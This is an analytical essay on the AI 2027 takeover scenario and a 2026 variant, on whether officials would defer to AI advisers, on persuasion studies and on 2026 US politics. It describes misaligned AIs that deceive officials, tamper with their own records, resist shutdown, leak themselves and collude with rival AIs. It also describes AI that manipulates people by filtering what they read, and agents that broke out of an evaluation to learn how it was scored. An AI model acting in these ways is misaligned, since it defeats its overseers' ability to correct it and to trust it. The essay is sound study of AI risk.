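In the group's 2026 scenario, the President orders two American AIs to test each other, and this exposes the misaligned one, Agent-4. The other, Elara-3, is an aligned system from a competing company. Agent-4 tampers with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the results are ambiguous, but they are enough for the White House to shut Agent-4 down. Elara-3 is telling the truth, and the government has no reason to regard it as an enemy weapon. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors are months behind, and none of them has an honest AI of comparable ability to make the accusation.

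### Whose help the AIs need

When American officials plan for a rogue AI in August 2027, they worry more about it working with a foreign adversary than about it acting alone. The AI Futures Project compares such an alliance to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés escaped from Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, and eventually destroyed the capital with a mostly local army.

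The officials are right that a rogue AI would need human allies, but Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 find theirs at home. Each government watches for an AI that might join the enemy while it arms its own. American generals give Agent-5 weapons and American investors build its factories, so it never has to defect to Beijing. DeepCent-2 gets the same help in China.

The analogy is imperfect because Cortés's allies knew he was a foreigner and were fighting an enemy of their own, whereas officials in AI 2027 do not know their AI adviser is on a different side. Smallpox also severely weakened the Aztecs, so the conquest is less clear evidence of what a small force can achieve through alliances.

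Officials could also be helping a human leader without knowing it. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner imagines that OpenBrain's chief executive secretly makes its AIs loyal to him and becomes the real power behind the American president. In this scenario too, China and its weaker AI negotiate a division of Earth and space, but they settle it with the chief executive before the two presidents meet for the ceremony. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming no AI takes over first.

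The coup and the race ending differ in whose wishes the AI serves, and nobody can see this from outside. Even the chief executive cannot tell a loyal AI from one that is using him and will later turn on him. Kastner suggests that this uncertainty might deter people from attempting a coup.

### Two bargains that humans survive

In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 responds to the failed accusation by approaching Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge. It admits it cares nothing about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, they get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 would also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more. The AIs write a public peace treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want, and design Consensus-1 to enforce both the public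 and private terms.

The AIs make their deal the same way as in the race ending, but Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Humans survive because Safer-4 is working for some of them, and the American government helps deceive the Chinese government. Around 2030, AI systems sabotage the Chinese government's attempts to suppress protests, and the government falls in a bloodless coup.

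The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario changes two of AI 2027's assumptions. Three American companies start 2027 within a month of one another in AI development, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2. After both countries stop running Agent-4, it leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. These events are much closer to what the officials in AI 2027 feared.

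Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of many weapons, but estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10%. In December 2027, after Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the United States and its allies the remaining quarter. The misaligned AIs get a larger share than their strength would justify because they are willing to risk a war, while Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths it would cause. As in the slowdown ending, the White House knows the private terms and the other governments do not.

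The deal is also harder to enforce than in AI 2027. The AIs need almost a year to manufacture enough chips for Consensus-1, so in the meantime governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut high-speed cables between the remaining chips. The economy suffers badly, and the treaty could collapse at any time, but it holds. Humans keep Earth but permanently lose three-quarters of what they might have had in space.

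Kokotajlo comments that so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty feels a little too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks America might instead have kept racing and won, or the crisis might have led to a world war. The scenario's author first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both ran into problems. The author was surprised to arrive at an ending so like AI 2027's slowdown, and cannot tell whether Consensus-1, an idea taken from AI 2027, returned because of something about the world or a lack of imagination. The second scenario therefore adds little independent support for the first.

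## Whether officials would be captured this way

Agent-5 obtains weapons, factories and finally a treaty because American officials keep taking its advice. If real officials would defer to an AI less readily than AI 2027 supposes, the events of the race ending would stall long before the AIs could negotiate a treaty.

### Officials already have biased advisers

Governments have always relied on experts with interests of their own, as a commenter pointed out in reply to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, which Cody Rushing posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies survive. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause about as much trouble as human ones, unless events became so strange that leaders could not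 follow them even with help from advisers who disagreed with one another.

Rushing, who has run tabletop exercises that the AI 2027 team designed, replied that such an AI would be an assistant as well as an adviser. It would summarise documents and conversations, so it would decide much of what an official reads. Rushing suspects that biased human advisers have done limited harm because each could influence only a few decision-makers, who still did the important thinking themselves, considered what an adviser stood to gain, and talked to people who disagreed.

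The post imagines an AI that wants a busy politician to distrust a longtime aide. The chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work. A think-tank report criticizes his past advice, and constituents send angry emails about an issue he said to ignore. The AI helped bring about all of these seemingly separate confirmations. When the politician asks for the case for trusting the aide, the AI supplies the weakest arguments available. The claim that the aide can't be trusted is surprising, but many of the AI's earlier surprising claims turned out to be true.

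A politician can discount a general who always wants more missiles, because the bias is predictable and other people point it out. Filtering makes a bias harder to predict and makes it less likely that anyone will point it out. The AI's control is still incomplete, since the aide can walk into the office and defend himself. Rushing expects the politician to treat that as one argument against many, and compares him to tobacco executives who kept insisting that smoking was safe. Those executives had money at stake, however, and the evidence did eventually persuade governments, though this took decades and Agent-5 needs only about two years.

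The commenter then partly agreed. Officials would probably be strongly tempted to defer to AIs somewhere between Agent-4 and Agent-5 on every strategic question, but the commenter attributed this to the AIs' competence rather than their persuasiveness. This is close to AI 2027's view that Agent-5 could succeed with no more charm than an ordinary lobbyist. Officials could play an AI slightly better than human experts off against their other advisers, but they would have much more trouble doing that with an AI whose reasoning none of those advisers could follow.

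### What persuasion experiments measure

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly involve much briefer contact. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI instructed to change their minds, and rated the statements again. A typical version of the AI moved opinion 9.4 points further than a control condition did, and the researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points.

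Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. But in the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A month later, participants retained around two-fifths of the change that one model, GPT-4o, had produced.

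*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap only slightly. But when the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI seems to have won largely by making more claims, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

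Fading would matter less for Agent-5, which talks to officials for hours every day and can renew its influence before each decision. It also spends most of that time helping them, whereas the AIs in these experiments were strangers arguing for one side. But officials have careers to protect, as well as staff and rivals. A ten-point shift on a survey question is also a much smaller change than agreeing to put an AI in charge of weapons.

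There is less evidence about repeated advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had personal information about them. But people can think highly of an adviser without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet their donations did not differ from those of people who received no advice. In the debaters study, an AI instructed to raise money for Save the Children was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. The results may depend on whether the AI is pushing for a particular decision.

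Officials also need to learn from experience whether an adviser deserves their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had each participant answer five difficult reasoning questions with advice from an AI that was either always right or always wrong. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, participants followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

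Feedback of this kind would protect officials from an adviser that was usually wrong. But Agent-5 gives good advice wherever anyone can check it and slants the rest, so most of the feedback officials get would be reassuring. Jones and colleagues tested something similar. Some assistants gave four correct answers and then argued for a false one, and participants moved towards the false answer about as far as they moved towards these assistants' final answers in general. This group had only 24 students, who answered puzzles alone with little at stake.

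### A second AI to check the first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. He thinks people should have AIs that run on their own devices, are loyal to them and point out manipulation. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person "plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". Buterin admits that the whole population is unlikely to have such tools in time, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. He says many of them already consult several AIs.

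Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and commented on individual passages. He mainly replied that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, although OpenBrain thinks it has. Academics or a small company might align a human-level AI in 2028, but by then it would be too late, and Agent-5 might be hindering them with regulation and distractions. In the same discussion, Lifland suggested that people might not need to build an aligned AI if they could find a reliable way to test whether an existing one is aligned. Agent-5 would have to keep them from finding such a test.

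Kokotajlo also doubts that a loyal AI six months behind the leading AI could compete with it. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to delay that company by more than three months. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months might not matter much, because an AI takeover and the defences against it would both require years of physical construction. Davidson's reply applies better to bioweapons, which Buterin also discusses, than to persuasion, because Agent-5 wins over most senior officials within a few months without having to build anything first.

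Davidson also proposed a way to catch an AI that withholds good ideas. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive technologies, ask human experts for their own 50, and investigate anything important that the AI had left out. Kokotajlo answered that experts would disagree about what was important, so an omission would prove little. As a comparison, he said that OpenAI has not made many governance reforms that outsiders think it should, yet this does not persuade everyone that the company is acting in bad faith.

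Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, objected that OpenAI would have to respond if the government and most of civil society jointly pressured it, and that OpenBrain's staff would have comparable power over their own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrusted Agent-5, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few junior employees who were worried. The argument therefore depends partly on who is suspicious at the start, and in AI 2027 OpenBrain has already overruled or dismissed many of the people who were suspicious.

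A checker that was not fully loyal might still be useful, as long as it did not share Agent-5's interests. In AI 2027, the weaker Agent-3 helps expose Agent-4, although the Oversight Committee votes to keep using Agent-4. Rushing thinks officials who hear two AIs contradict each other might distrust both, pick a favourite or dismiss the dispute as a glitch. The two AIs might also collude, as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do.

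Buterin's proposal therefore looks most useful early, while officials can still judge for themselves whether a checker is right and are not yet attached to the AI it criticises. Kokotajlo agrees that slower progress would leave more room for defences. He also expects reality to be messier than the story, but thinks humans would be in a grim position once the company and the government trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

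### How likely are all the steps together?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, complains in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that AI 2027 gives no probabilities for the steps in its story. He calls the story a "house of improbable longshots". To show how small the combined odds could be, he supposes that the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which he thinks may be ridiculously generous. The chance of all eight is then about 4 in 100 billion.

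Five per cent already looks too low for some of the steps. Marcus expected AI research agents to remain little more than demonstrations for years, but they already speed up AI research considerably. He also says the whole scenario fails if any step does not happen. That is true of the exact story, but a step that happens three years late may still lead to the same result.

His basic point holds even with much more favourable numbers. The political route could be divided into six steps:

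1. The leading AI is misaligned.
2. The company keeps using it after a warning.
3. The President rejects a pause.
4. Senior officials come to depend on the AI.
5. Nobody exposes it.
6. It reaches a deal with its foreign rival.

If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of happening and the steps are independent, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The result depends heavily on the chance assumed for each step, since 90% gives 53% and 60% gives 5%.

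These steps are probably not independent, because an intense race with China would make several of them more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a race, and each step has a 95% chance of happening with the race and a 65% chance without it. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but if the steps are otherwise independent, the chance of all six rises to about 41%. Dependence can also lower the chance of all six. For example, a public scandal over the company's decision to keep using its AI might make officials less willing to rely on it. If we know only that each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all six could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

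A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened. If those estimates are all 80%, the combined probability is 26%, however closely the steps are related. But people often find such estimates difficult because they have to imagine a world where several unusual things have already happened.

The 26% also covers only one route to power. An AI far ahead of its rivals might not need the deal with China, and one that officials disliked might still gain power through the military systems it ran. If a quarter of the futures that miss a step end with a misaligned AI in power anyway, the total rises from 26% to about 45%. All these numbers are invented, and Marcus is right that AI 2027 does not supply real ones. But his calculation gives the odds of only one story, and misaligned AI could gain power through governments in many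 others.

### How American politics treated AI in 2026

Real politicians might resist AI sooner than the White House does in AI 2027, or they might be less far-sighted than that administration, which plans for a rogue AI in August 2027. Short-sightedness would make some of the story's details wrong, but it would mostly make capture easier, since officials who had never considered the danger would have even less reason to question Agent-5. The events of 2026 give some idea of how officials behave, although no official then had an adviser like Agent-5.

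According to Rushing's post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He said leading models would "very soon" be on every classified and unclassified network. This makes the government's rapid adoption of AI in the scenario more believable. But an official can use an AI to summarise documents without trusting it on strategy, and installing several companies' models makes it easier to compare their advice.

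At the same time, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), says the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

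Officials in this dispute were suspicious of a company that might limit what they could do with its AI. Agent-5 would give them little cause for that kind of suspicion, because it is gracious, helpful and backed by a company eager to please the government. The Pentagon also had other suppliers to turn to, so the dispute doesn't show whether officials would give up an AI they had come to like and that was far better than any alternative.

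Then, in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. The incident makes it more plausible that copies of Agent-5 could pass secrets between separate government systems. But these agents left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct what they had done, and Agent-5 would have to avoid leaving such evidence for years.

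OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A state government was evidently willing to confront a leading AI company over visible harm, but it took four months to sue. In AI 2027, Agent-5 tries to avoid any visible harm that could lead to a lawsuit.

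In October the Federal Trade Commission also confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation, which reportedly covers safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News (2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission evidently wants more than the companies' word that their products are safe. But Congress also issues subpoenas in AI 2027, and OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Investigators can obtain a company's documents and question its executives, but executives who have been fooled by their own AI will give wrong answers even if they answer honestly.

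The November elections fit the scenario less well. Democrats won both houses of Congress while a Republican remained president, and in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the publication Transformer (2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong legislation is now much more likely, although it would still need the President's signature.

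An opposition Congress with its own reasons to investigate would make it harder for a company to deal only with the President, as OpenBrain does. But voters worried about electricity bills have not said whether their representatives should take strategic advice from an AI, and in the scenario, partisan suspicion fades once both parties consult the same AI. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, eleven months before its most powerful members start talking to Agent-5 in the scenario.
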